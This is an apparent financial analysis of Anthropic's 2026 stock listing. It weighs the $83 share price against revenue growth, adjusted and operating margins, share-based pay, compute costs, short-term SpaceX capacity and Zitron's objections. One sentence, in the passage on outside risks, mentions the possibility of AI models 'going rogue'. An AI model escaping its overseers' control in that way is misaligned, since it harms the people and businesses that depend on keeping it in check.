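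A lab's lead also has to be in models that people can buy. In August, when OpenAI was holding back its Astra model and had announced a two-week pause in training, Dylan Patel warned that revenue per megawatt would stall if labs kept their best work off the market while others caught up. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new flagship models in November, so this problem has eased for now.

In Hobart's less demanding version of the optimistic case, a lab could do well without outbidding everyone, because businesses that need a great deal of capital tend to support several large companies. Cloud computing, for example, supports three with double-digit market shares. But being among the leaders doesn't guarantee a profit. In the same podcast, Dylan Patel relayed a belief that OpenAI might start to make money in the third quarter. OpenAI took in $10 billion that quarter but made enormous losses,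 according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

Even if the optimists are right about margins, growth and the lead, profits may not appear in the accounts for years. Dylan Patel expects labs to give customers a shrinking share of their compute as each megawatt becomes more valuable, because they would rather build more capable AI than pay dividends. Dwarkesh Patel asked how shareholders would react to this. If a lab with 20 gigawatts could earn $100 billion from each, moving another tenth of its gigawatts from customers to training would mean giving up $200 billion of revenue a year. Anthropic now has public shareholders who can object, although its founders keep much of the control. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, expects these shareholders to watch for progress towards a business that no longer needs to keep raising capital. A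 lab that follows Dylan Patel's logic would delay that progress for as long as its research seemed worth more than its sales.

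## The case that investing takes a leap of faith

Sceptics and optimists both argue from Anthropic's accounts, but a third view holds that the accounts can't settle the question. Almost all of the profit that would justify buying the shares lies years ahead, and no earlier company has grown in a way that helps much with forecasting it. Even an investor who reads the whole prospectus carefully will therefore have to take a leap of faith.

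This view is appealing because Anthropic's accounts are compatible with very different levels of future revenue. The company took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If revenue grows by 10% a quarter, it will reach $36 billion a quarter after two years. At 25%, it will reach $101 billion, about as much as Alphabet, Google's parent company, averaged per quarter in 2025. Both rates would be a sharp slowdown from the third quarter's 47%.

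Few commentators hold this view in a pure form. Most who come close to it lean one way, usually towards doubt about the price.

### Which companies to compare it with

In *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, Armstrong (2026) calls Anthropic a remarkable business and asks how much has to go right to justify its price. He opens with two descriptions of the company. In the first, a company whose AI writes painfully bad marketing copy promises to cure cancer, which Armstrong calls "ridiculous-sounding". In the second, the promise comes from the fastest-growing company ever, with more than $100 billion in cash. Both descriptions are fair, and how believable the promise sounds depends a good deal on which one the reader starts from.

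Forecasters usually deal with this sort of problem by looking at similar cases, but it isn't obvious which cases are similar to Anthropic. Parekh (2026), a post in *AI* about a podcast conversation with the investor Ram Ahluwalia, uses the heading "growth not seen in 70 years" for its hopeful half. An illustration in the same post shows a bloom of new AI life, of which 80 to 90 percent fades within three to five years. A forecaster who compares Anthropic with AI start-ups would expect it to fail, while one who compares it with companies that have $17 billion of quarterly sales would expect it to last a long time, because companies of that size rarely vanish.

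There is at least one partial precedent for a technology company doubling its sales from roughly Anthropic's present size and making a large profit. Nvidia's revenue rose from $61 billion in the year to January 2024 to $130 billion in the following year, and more than half of that was net profit. But Nvidia earned most of that money by selling chips for AI, and the dispute is about whether the companies that use those chips can earn enough to pay for them.

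Informed people have also misjudged Anthropic before. Hobart admits taking a while to see it as a serious business, because it looked like a more cautious, less commercial version of OpenAI. That judgement was reasonable at the time, but wrong. This supports the third view a little, because it shows how badly early evidence can mislead. But we know the judgement was wrong from Anthropic's sales, which anyone can now check, so the mistake is hardly a reason to give up on evidence.

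### Anthropic's own description of the bet

Anthropic asks investors to accept a very large claim about the future. In their letter at the front of the prospectus, the co-founders describe AI as "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" (TechSpot, *Anthropic files to go public*, 2026). The company also concedes that its investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance" (Collins, *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, 2026).

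The investments make sense only when compared with revenue that Anthropic hasn't earned yet, and the company more or less admits this. Rubio-Licht reports that in the November amendment, Anthropic told investors it needs "significant" revenue growth to meet its "substantial and growing financial obligations". It expects about $448 billion of those obligations to come due before the end of 2030.

(Collins's headline also mentions losses of more than $80 billion, but those came mostly from the convertible notes.)

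Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. Yet its business plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, depends on getting AI to improve AI. An investor can estimate the value of a normal company from its customers, prices and costs. To value Anthropic's plan, the investor also has to estimate the probability that AI will take over most AI research and that Anthropic will be the one to profit from it, which can't be calculated from the company's accounts.

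### What $83 a share assumes

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, above its proposed range. *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (Irish Times, 2026) gives the valuation as $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares in all. *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a larger sum because it includes a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen investors outside the public offering. The difference suggests that the placement raised about $26 billion.

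The sale raised a record amount of money, but SpaceX had listed at a higher valuation, $1.77 trillion, in June. Gerut (2026) reported in August that some of Anthropic's backers expected $2 trillion or more. The final valuation was a quarter below $2 trillion but 55% above the $965 billion at which private investors had last bought in.

Strong demand for the shares is some evidence that well-informed people think the price is fair, but it is weaker evidence than usual because some of the buyers gain from Anthropic's spending. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* that Google, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC were among the cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before a public sale. All three make money when AI companies buy more capacity, and a supplier might sensibly accept a poor return on the shares to keep a very good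 customer growing.

Anthropic's recent profits are far too small to justify its valuation. Even the second quarter's operating profit of $974 million, multiplied by four, is only $3.9 billion a year. The valuation is about 385 times that pre-tax figure.

To see what would justify it, an investor can work backwards from a price-earnings multiple, which is a company's value divided by its annual net profit. At a multiple of 30, a value of $1.5 trillion requires $50 billion of net profit a year. If Anthropic keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales as net profit, it needs $200 billion of revenue. The third quarter's revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, so sales would have to roughly triple. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

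| Price-earnings multiple | Net profit required | Revenue at a 15% net margin | Revenue at a 25% net margin | Revenue at a 35% net margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $75 billion | $500 billion | $300 billion | $214 billion |
| 30 | $50 billion | $333 billion | $200 billion | $143 billion |
| 40 | $37.5 billion | $250 billion | $150 billion | $107 billion |

The easiest case in the table requires sales at 1.6 times the current annual rate, and the hardest requires more than seven times. Investors usually pay a multiple of 40 only when they expect profits to keep growing quickly, so even the easiest case assumes rapid profit growth after Anthropic reaches the required sales.

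These figures are also too low for buyers to earn a return. If Anthropic reaches $50 billion of profit in five years and the multiple is 30, the company will be worth $1.5 trillion, which is what buyers paid, so they will have earned nothing. A buyer who wants 10% a year needs the company to be worth $2.4 trillion by then. At the same multiple and a 25% margin, that takes $80 billion of profit and about $320 billion of revenue.

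Issuing new shares further increases the profit Anthropic needs to reward investors. Stratechery's *Anthropic*, in a one-line summary of the prospectus, describes the core business as very profitable, but warns that competition may take away the profits and that investors face "endless dilution". If Anthropic issues 3% more shares each year to pay staff and raise money, it will have 16% more after five years, and will need about $93 billion of profit and $370 billion of revenue to give the same buyer the same return.

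Going from $68 billion to $370 billion in five years means growing by about 40% a year. That is modest for Anthropic, which grew by more than that in the third quarter alone. The margin looks harder to achieve, because even without the donation-matching charge, Anthropic would have kept only about 8% of that quarter's revenue before tax. So an investor who buys at $83 needs more faith in the margin than in the growth, although commentators tend to write about the growth.

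A frontier lab could also turn a profit without being worth the price investors paid. If Anthropic settled into a steady net profit of $10 billion a year, the optimists would have been right that the business can pay for itself. But at 30 times profit, the company would be worth $300 billion, and people who bought at $83 would have lost 80% of their money. Rolfes (2026) made a similar distinction in the subtitle of *Anthropic*, a June note for the research firm PitchBook: "Quality confirmed. Price pending." The price was then $965 billion.

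### A small chance of an enormous payoff

Some investors would say that margins and multiples are the wrong way to judge an investment in AI, because AI could make its owners richer than any company has ever been. The Blind Squirrel (2026), in *The Average of Zero and Infinity is*, a newsletter addressed to "non-believers", quotes a line popular on Sand Hill Road, the traditional home of Silicon Valley's venture capital firms: "the average of zero and infinity is infinity". The line is a joke about expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their likelihood. If one outcome is infinitely good, the expected value is infinite however unlikely that outcome is, so any price is worth paying.

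The newsletter's pseudonymous author replies by asking how many shares such an investor should buy. The answer is one, since one share of something infinitely valuable is already enough, but a company can't fund many data centres by selling each investor a single share. The author then replaces infinity with a deliberately extravagant $120 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, to have a number to work with.

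Suppose Anthropic will be worth either $120 trillion or nothing in ten years. An investor who wants 10% a year needs the expected value in ten years to be 2.6 times today's price, or $3.9 trillion. The shares are a fair bet if the chance of reaching $120 trillion is about 3.2%. Anthropic is worth about $460 billion today if that chance is 1%, and $2.3 trillion if it is 5%.

I can't think of a quarterly figure that an investor could use to tell a 1% chance from a 5% one, and this is the hardest part of the third view to rebut.

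Even a believer should stake only a small share of their wealth at odds like these. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, that share is p − (1 − p)/b, where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. In this example b is about 30 after allowing for the ten-year wait. The formula gives a little under 2% of the investor's wealth if the chance of winning is 5%, and roughly zero if it is 3.2%.

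But the two-outcome version leaves out the most likely futures. A company with $17 billion of quarterly sales will probably end up worth something between nothing and a year of world output, and the ordinary calculation with margins and multiples works well enough for that middle range. Investors rely most on faith when they think $83 is too much to pay for the middle range and buy anyway.

### Trusting the people in charge

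Shareholders also have to trust Anthropic's managers because they can't replace them. The cover of Anthropic's October prospectus describes a "novel" structure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Shareholders vote on the other directors, but a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes, so the investors who bought shares in November couldn't outvote it even if they all voted the same way.

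Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much the company would be willing to pay for safety. If so, investors who believe the prospectus may expect more profit than the managers intend to pursue. Still, founders keep voting control of many technology companies, and those companies' shareholders have often done well, but the trust and the legal duty to balance interests are more unusual.

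### How this differs from any young company

All young companies ask investors to believe in profits that don't exist yet. Amazon was losing money when it listed in 1997, and no one could have told from its early accounts what it would become. Anthropic's investors need less faith than Amazon's did in one respect, because customers already spend billions of dollars on its product.

The price makes the bigger difference. Amazon's share sale valued it at about $438 million, so it could grow a hundredfold and still be a fairly ordinary large company. The same growth would take Anthropic from $1.5 trillion to $150 trillion, more than The Blind Squirrel's extravagant figure. Investors in young companies usually accept a high risk of failure because a few winners can repay them many times over. Anthropic's buyers take on much of a young company's uncertainty with far less room for gains that large.

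Some of the uncertainty comes from outside the business. In *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview with Rolfes, Lauricella raises local opposition to data centres and the possibility of AI models going rogue. Either could hurt Anthropic badly, even after a run of excellent quarters.

Investors' belief also affects the result. *Anthropic's $2 Trillion Debut Comes With a Billion-Dollar Warning* (Remsburg, 2026) presents Eric Fry's analysis of how much Anthropic must spend to sustain its growth, and what happens if financing gets more expensive. Suppose it needs another $100 billion. At $83 a share, it has to issue 1.2 billion new shares, which increases the number of shares by about 7%. At half that price, it has to issue 2.4 billion, or 13%. A fall in confidence therefore makes the plan more expensive for the remaining shareholders, which gives them a reason to be less confident.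 Many young companies face this problem, but few have signed contracts on the scale of Anthropic's $895 billion.

Betting that AI will transform the economy and that Anthropic will keep a large share of the gains can fairly be called a leap of faith. The phrase is a poor fit for the narrower question of whether the company can cover its costs, because investors should be able to answer much of that from the next few sets of accounts.

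### Figures that would replace faith with evidence

The share price is not much help so far. In *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, written on the morning the shares began trading, Ingram (2026) recalls covering a new stock that soared during its first day and closed exactly where it had started. Remsburg's headline ten days later refers to a "$2 trillion debut". Taken literally, that means about $111 a share, a third more than buyers paid in the offering. But the $2 trillion figure had been circulating since August, so the headline may reflect expectations more than a closing price. A rise of that size would mean only that other investors had become more hopeful, and it would raise the profit that a new buyer needs at a multiple of 30 from $50 billion to $67 billion.

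Compute as a share of revenue would be much more informative. It rose from 48% in the second quarter to 58% in the third, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). To reach a net margin of 25%, a company taxed at the US federal rate of 21% needs a pre-tax margin of about 32%. Anthropic's costs other than compute and the donation charge were about 34% of third-quarter revenue. If these other costs stay at that share, compute has to fall to about 35% of revenue. If they fall to 25% as the company grows, compute can take 43%. If compute moved towards 35–43% of revenue over several quarters, that would be good evidence for the margin that the share price assumes. Several more quarters near 58% would be good evidence against it.

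Revenue growth has more room to fall short. Reaching $370 billion in five years requires growth of about 9% a quarter, so Anthropic could slow sharply from 47% and stay on course. But if growth fell below 9% within the next year or so, the company would need a much higher margin or multiple to justify $83. The number of shares also matters, because issuing more of them can keep profit per share nearly flat even when revenue grows quickly.

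The next evidence should come from Anthropic's first annual report, due by the end of March 2027. Investors can then work out the results for the fourth quarter, the first with Claude Fable 5.2 on sale, by subtracting the published nine-month figures from the full-year figures.

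## Which measure of profit to trust

Whether Anthropic made a profit in the third quarter of 2026 depends on the measure, as the test of SemiAnalysis's forecast showed. The operating result is the best place to start, because Anthropic can't choose which costs to leave out of it. The third-quarter result needs one correction, for a large charge that has little to do with AI.

### The 2026 results by quarter

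| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating result | loss of about $1.67 billion | profit of $974 million | loss of $567 million |
| Operating margin | −35% | 8% | −3% |
| Adjusted operating result | loss of about $0.6 billion | profit of about $2.2 billion | profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% |
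| Net result | part of a first-half loss of $80.7 billion | part of a first-half loss of $80.7 billion | loss of $23.3 billion |

The figures come from the unaudited accounts in the October filing and the November amendment, as reported by Rijo and by the research firm Sacra in its profile *Anthropic* (2026). The first-quarter operating loss is the first-half loss of $693 million plus the second quarter's profit, which offset part of it. The first-quarter adjusted figures are calculated by subtracting the second quarter's adjusted result from the first-half adjusted profit of $1.62 billion in Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026).

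Every operating measure improved enormously between the first quarter and the second. They disagree about the third. The operating result got worse by $1.5 billion, while the adjusted profit rose by $300 million but shrank as a share of revenue. (The net result is no help, since $21.9 billion of the third-quarter loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.)

### From an operating loss to an adjusted profit

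To get its adjusted operating profit, Anthropic puts back pay in shares and charitable contributions that use no cash. For the third quarter, the steps are:

| Step | Amount added | Result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | | −$0.57 billion | −3% |
| Put back charges for matching employees' donations | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | 8% |
| Put back pay in shares | about $1.1 billion | about $2.5 billion | 15% |

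The total of $2.5 billion is from Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, and the $1.1 billion is what remains once the donation charge is accounted for. It could include some smaller charitable gifts. (Deutscher prints the operating loss as $536 million, but the nine-month loss of $1,260 million minus the first-half loss of $693 million leaves $567 million, the figure in the amendment.)

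The case for leaving pay in shares out of the profit figure is that no money leaves the company. Labs also differ in how much of their pay they give in shares, so leaving it out can make two labs easier to compare. And the recorded cost depends partly on what the shares were worth when the company promised them, which may have little to do with how the business did this quarter.

But employees accept shares in place of cash. If Anthropic stopped granting them, it would have to pay much higher salaries or lose staff, and the cost would reappear in the adjusted figures. For now, existing owners bear this cost, because each new share reduces their part of the company. Warren Buffett has made this objection since the 1990s, and it seems decisive to me for a company whose main asset, apart from its models, is a few thousand people whom rivals want to hire.

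The recorded cost of paying employees in shares is probably too low. American rules generally require a company to value shares on the day it grants them and spread that amount over the years in which the employee earns them. Suppose that in September 2025, when Anthropic was worth $183 billion, it promised an engineer $1 million of shares over four years. The accounts would show a cost of $250,000 a year. At the November 2026 listing price, the shares would be worth several million dollars, and the owners would give up all of that.

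The donation charge is harder to classify. It uses no cash, so Anthropic presumably makes its contribution in shares. Excluding the charge makes sense when judging whether building and selling AI can be profitable, because the programme isn't part of training models or serving customers, and a lab without one wouldn't have the cost. The amount can also vary widely between quarters, depending on when employees give.

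Shareholders, however, have reason to count Anthropic's matching of employee donations as an expense. Matching is a staff benefit and so a kind of pay, and shares given to a charity dilute shareholders exactly as much as shares given to an engineer. The expense may well recur, because many employees became very rich on paper when the company listed and some intend to give away much of that wealth.

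So the two questions need different figures. The middle row of the table, which counts pay in shares but not the donation charge, is the most useful for judging whether a frontier lab can make a profit. On that measure, the margin barely changed, from 8.4% in the second quarter to 8.5% in the third.

This is a little surprising, because both the operating result and the adjusted margin got worse. The reason is that pay in shares hardly changed, at about $1.2 billion in the second quarter and $1.1 billion in the third, while revenue grew by nearly half. Pay in shares therefore fell from roughly 10% of revenue to 6%, which offset the extra cost of compute rented at short notice. The adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares in both quarters, so it doesn't reflect this fall.

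I wouldn't rely on the close match between 8.4% and 8.5%. The share-based pay figures come from rounded numbers, and if Anthropic also made some charitable contributions in the second quarter, that quarter's margin was slightly higher. But a roughly flat margin describes the business better than a fall into loss or a rise in profit.

### The second profitable quarter that Anthropic promised

The Irish Times' *Anthropic tells investors it will be profitable for second straight quarter* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report, appeared on 14 September, with two weeks of the quarter left. According to *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic had told shareholders that it expected positive adjusted operating income, which is a narrower claim than the headline's.

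The forecast was correct on the adjusted measure that Anthropic used, by about $2.5 billion. It was also correct for operating profit without the donation charge and for cash from operations, which came to about $2.7 billion. It was wrong for operating profit under accounting rules and for net profit, so dropping the word "adjusted" made the forecast incorrect.

Readers in September couldn't easily have known what the word covered. According to Dina, Bloomberg described the excluded costs as exceptional or one-time items. That arguably fits the donation charge but not pay in shares, which is a normal cost every quarter. So Gruber's complaint about undefined accounting methods was fair at the time, though the prospectus has since defined the word.

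### How an 11% margin became 15%

Bloomberg's early figure for the third quarter's adjusted margin was 11%, which Mowshowitz repeated without defining "adjusted". The amendment's figure was 15%, a difference of about $700 million in profit that no public reconciliation has explained.

Higher revenue explains only a small part of the increase in margin. The amendment showed $156 million more revenue than the early report. Even if that extra revenue had come at no extra cost, the margin would have risen only from 11% to just under 12%.

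The two figures can't differ simply because one included a whole category of costs that the other left out. Putting back only the donation charge gives a margin of about 8%, and putting back only pay in shares gives about 3%, neither of which is close to 11%.

That makes a preliminary estimate the most likely explanation. Anthropic published its first prospectus only 26 days after the quarter ended, and Mowshowitz doubted that it could prepare full accounts to the required standard in that time. A company that hasn't yet received all the bills from its compute suppliers has to estimate some of them. An estimate that was $540 million too high, or 3% of revenue, would account for the rest of the gap. This is an inference, though, and some narrower difference in what the two figures excluded could have contributed.

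### The claim of gross margins above 80%

The September reports also put Anthropic's gross margin above 80%, which would mean Anthropic spends less than $20 answering requests that bring in $100. The figure doesn't subtract the cost of training or the share of sales that Amazon and other partners keep.

The accounts have a single line for all compute, so they can't confirm the number directly. But it fits with other evidence. If 40% of Anthropic's compute served customers, as Dylan Patel estimates for a lab in general, that part took 19% of second-quarter revenue, which implies a gross margin of 81%. For the third quarter, the same split implies 77%. (Patel was describing capacity rather than cost, so this is only a rough check.)

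An older figure for Anthropic is much lower. In June, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) described internal projections that gross margins would rise from roughly 50% to 77% by 2028. Three months later, Anthropic had apparently already passed the 2028 target. Some of the increase must be real, since answers had become far cheaper to produce, but some may come from a change in which costs the margin excludes, so plotting the two figures on one chart would be unwise.

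### Booking partner sales in full or in part

Anthropic counts the partner's cut as revenue based on its interpretation of American accounting rules. Under those rules, the company that controls the service before the customer receives it is the principal and books the full price, while an agent books only its fee. Anthropic regards itself as the principal and the cloud providers as distribution channels.

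According to Patience, OpenAI did the opposite with its sales through Microsoft, recording only its own share, about 20 cents of each dollar a customer spent. Patience calls both methods defensible. Anthropic was using its method when it went public.

Partial booking would change Anthropic's revenue much less than that example suggests, because Amazon and Google keep only about 16 cents of each dollar. Suppose that 2025 rate still held in the third quarter, 48% of sales went through the clouds as in the first half, and serving customers cost exactly a fifth of the full revenue.

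| Third quarter of 2026 | Partner sales in full | Partner sales after the partner's cut |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | about $15.65 billion |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $567 million |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | 16% |
| Gross margin | 80% before the partner's cut, 72% after it | 78% |

Booking revenue in full makes it about 8% larger and the adjusted margin slightly smaller, since the same profit is divided by more revenue. A company that cared only about its operating margin would prefer to book in part. The 80% gross margin can mislead readers because it includes the partner's cut in Anthropic's revenue but not in its costs, which makes it the highest of the three results.

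### Zitron's objections, checked against the filing

In a May essay, when only leaked forecasts were available, Zitron called Anthropic's expected second-quarter profit a "swindle". Most of the essay's objections can now be checked against the filings, and some hold up much better than others.

The most substantial objection concerns SpaceX. Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, with a reduced fee in May and June. Zitron argued that the reduction fell in exactly the two months that could produce a profit, and that Anthropic would return to losses when the full fee began in July.

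SpaceX did charge Anthropic a reduced fee. Its prospectus, quoted in a forum discussion titled *SpaceX S-1*, describes "capacity ramping in May and June 2026 at a reduced fee". The full fee for those two months would have been $2.5 billion. If Anthropic paid less than about $1.5 billion, paying the full fee would have eliminated its $974 million second-quarter profit.

Whether this was a favour depends on how much capacity Anthropic received. If it got half the computers for half the fee, it received no discount. If it got nearly all of them for a third of the price, Zitron was right that the quarter looked better than it should have. The phrase "capacity ramping" suggests that the lower fee at least partly reflected fewer computers, but it doesn't rule out a large discount.

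The third quarter is a better test, because Anthropic owed the full fee for all three months, a total of $3.75 billion. Compute rose sharply, from 48% to 58% of revenue, and Anthropic reported an operating loss, as Zitron expected. But without the $2.0 billion donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion while paying SpaceX in full.

From the day it signed, Anthropic could also cancel the contract on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. By November it had instead expanded the relationship to deals worth more than $100 billion. It presumably thought the capacity was worth the full price, though it could be wrong.

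Zitron also suspected that Anthropic was counting customers' prepayments as revenue too early. In the essay's example, a business pays $50 million in advance for a year of use. Accounting rules require Anthropic to record that revenue only as the customer uses the service, which is about $4.2 million a month if use is steady. Recording all $50 million at once would count the revenue before the compute costs of providing the service.

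The accounts contain some evidence against this. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it hadn't yet recorded, up from $10.8 billion in June. A company that booked its contracts on signing wouldn't have such a large and growing balance. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the balance can include contracts that customers haven't paid for, and no auditor has signed off on the quarterly figures. Growth also slowed in the third quarter, as it would have if revenue had been booked early in the second. But nothing in the filing points to early booking, and Zitron offered it only as a guess.

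Another guess was that Anthropic had cut back training to free computers for paying customers. This is hard to check because compute is reported as a single line, but total spending on it rose from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second. If the gross margin was 70% in both quarters, serving customers cost about $1.4 billion in the first and $3.5 billion in the second, which leaves $2.0 billion and then $2.1 billion for training and other uses. If the margin rose to 80% in the second quarter, the remainder for that quarter would be $3.2 billion. These estimates show no sign of a cut, although training may have grown more slowly than everything else.

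Two of the objections were wrong. Zitron called the $974 million profit EBITDA, which excludes equipment depreciation, and said it fell outside standard accounting rules. The figure is an operating profit under those rules.

The other mistake concerns Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, who stated under oath in March 2026 that the company's revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. Zitron thought this was impossible to reconcile with reports of $4.5 billion in 2025 and rapid growth since. But the filed revenue for 2023 to 2025 adds up to $5.01 billion, so Rao's figure almost exactly matches Anthropic's lifetime revenue to the end of 2025. There was no hidden $4 billion, though "to date" was a loose way to describe a total that was two months old at a company growing this fast.

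Zitron found a smaller mismatch. He divided Anthropic's run-rate announcements by 12 and got about $5.25 billion for the first quarter, while the filing shows $4.73 billion. This kind of gap is normal for a fast-growing company. If sales rise every day, the rate on the last day of a month is higher than the month's average, so run-rate revenue exceeds the revenue the company books.

By the time of the public filing, Zitron had turned to the timing of the share sale, arguing on 28 October that Anthropic had deliberately gone to investors when it could show them its best quarter. The first filing did include results only through June. But Anthropic published its third-quarter loss five days after Zitron's essay and 16 days before it set the share price, so investors who paid $83 could have read about the loss before buying.

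### Cash from operations

Some optimists prefer to look at cash, which is harder to adjust. Anthropic's operating cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus the cash they pay out, was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $6.6 billion in the first nine months, according to Sacra. In the first nine months of 2025, its operations used up $2 billion. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't need new investors to pay its bills in 2026.

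Operating cash flow is weaker evidence of profit. In the first half, it was $4.6 billion better than the operating result. About half of the difference is share-based pay and other costs that Anthropic also leaves out of its adjusted profit. The other half, about $2.3 billion, probably came from interest on its cash balance and from the timing of payments. Cash flow is higher when customers pay in advance and when Anthropic hasn't yet paid its bills. Zitron's $50 million customer would add $50 million to cash flow on the day it paid, even if Anthropic recorded the revenue correctly.

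Operating cash flow also leaves out equipment purchases. Tully puts Anthropic's capital spending in the first half at $482 million, which leaves about $3.45 billion in free cash flow, the cash remaining after such purchases. Capital spending was small because Anthropic rented almost all of its computers, and rent counts as an operating cost. Neither cash flow figure includes the computing capacity that Anthropic has promised to pay for in later years.

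Tully reports that Anthropic now plans to buy some of its own chips and install them in data centres that other companies run. Suppose it spends $10 billion on chips that last five years. Free cash flow falls by $10 billion when it pays for them, operating profit falls by about $2 billion a year as they wear out, and operating cash flow doesn't fall at all. Operating cash flow would even rise if the new chips replaced rented ones, because the rent would stop. So as Anthropic buys more of its own computers, its operating cash flow will leave out more of what it spends on computing.

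## Whether compute costs grow faster than revenue

The sceptics' case depends on Anthropic's compute costs growing at least as fast as its revenue. Until the middle of 2026, they grew more slowly. Parekh calculates from the October filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter.

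### Compute per dollar of revenue

| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure | Per dollar of revenue | Growth in compute | Growth in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.94 billion | $2.51 | | |
| Q2 2025 | $1.39 billion | $1.77 | 47% | 109% |
| Q3 2025 | $2.05 billion | $1.48 | 47% | 76% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.95 billion | $1.45 | 44% | 48% |
| Q1 2026 | $3.39 billion | $0.72 | 15% | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $5.56 billion | $0.48 | 64% | 144% |
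| Q3 2026 | $9.86 billion | $0.58 | 78% | 47% |

(Parekh's ratio gives the first row. The rest come from subtracting shorter periods from longer ones, using the half-year totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the nine-month totals in Sacra's profile and the full-year figure from the leaked draft.)

Anthropic spent $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025 and 55 cents in the first half of 2026. Compute costs grew faster than revenue in only one of the six quarters for which the table gives growth rates, but that was the most recent one.

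Between the first and last quarters of 2025, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $1.7 billion and its quarterly compute costs rose by $2.0 billion, or about $1.20 for each extra dollar of revenue. The average compute cost per dollar of revenue still fell, because $1.20 was below the starting average of $2.51. Over the next two quarters, the added compute cost dropped to 27 cents per extra dollar of revenue, which is how Anthropic reached its first operating profit. It rose to 80 cents in the third quarter of 2026.

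The first quarter of 2026 is the most unusual in the table, because revenue more than doubled while compute spending rose by only 15%. Anthropic must have brought in far more revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. It may have run its models more efficiently, sold more expensive ones or moved machines from research to serving customers, but the accounts don't show how much each contributed. Moving machines would be the least encouraging explanation, since a lab can move a given machine out of research only once.

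### Five billion dollars of short-term compute

Anthropic's total operating costs rose by 66% in the third quarter, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, while revenue rose by 47%. Excluding the $2.0 billion donation charge, costs also rose by 47%.

That comparison is fair only if the second quarter had no similar charge. It can't have had one of that size, because everything Anthropic excluded from its adjusted profit that quarter, including stock compensation, came to only about $1.2 billion.

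Excluding the donation charge, costs grew 47%, the same rate as revenue, but compute rose 78% and all other costs only 13%. Compared with the second quarter, compute costs rose by ten cents per dollar of revenue, and other costs fell by the same amount. Other costs can't offset the growth in compute this way for long, because they are already down to 33 cents per dollar of revenue and Anthropic needs staff and a sales force.

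Anthropic blames the reversal mainly on its $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which made up just over half of the quarter's compute bill. According to the amendment, as quoted by Rijo, such capacity "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute procured under our multi-year commitments". The remaining $4.9 billion of the bill was less than Anthropic spent on all compute in the second quarter, so at least $700 million of the second-quarter bill was also short-term, unless Anthropic's longer-term capacity has since shrunk.

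Anthropic hasn't published the size of the premium. It would have to be about 50% to explain the whole rise from 48 to 58 cents, or about 75% after allowing for the short-term compute in the second quarter. A premium of that size is plausible. Dylan Patel estimates that SpaceX charged $25–40 million a megawatt when ordinary capacity cost $10–15 million, a premium of about 70% to 300%. If Anthropic paid double the long-term price, getting the same capacity under multi-year contracts would have cut the third-quarter bill to $7.4 billion, or 43 cents per dollar of revenue.

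Lower prices for Claude also explain a little of the rise. Nolan quotes Anthropic's estimate that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next. Adding that revenue back would make the third-quarter figure 56 cents.

In the third quarter, Anthropic needed more computing capacity than it had ordered and paid a high price for short-term capacity to cover the shortfall. This doesn't show that Claude has become less efficient to run. The company expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centres open.

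The bill for short-term compute may grow before it shrinks, though. SpaceX's full fee of $1.25 billion a month would account for $3.75 billion of the $5.0 billion short-term bill, if Anthropic classes it as short-term. Anthropic now has two SpaceX agreements, which will together cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). That is $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's total compute bill for the third quarter. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $80 billion at the end of October, or $20 billion a quarter. At that level, the two agreements would cost almost half of revenue.

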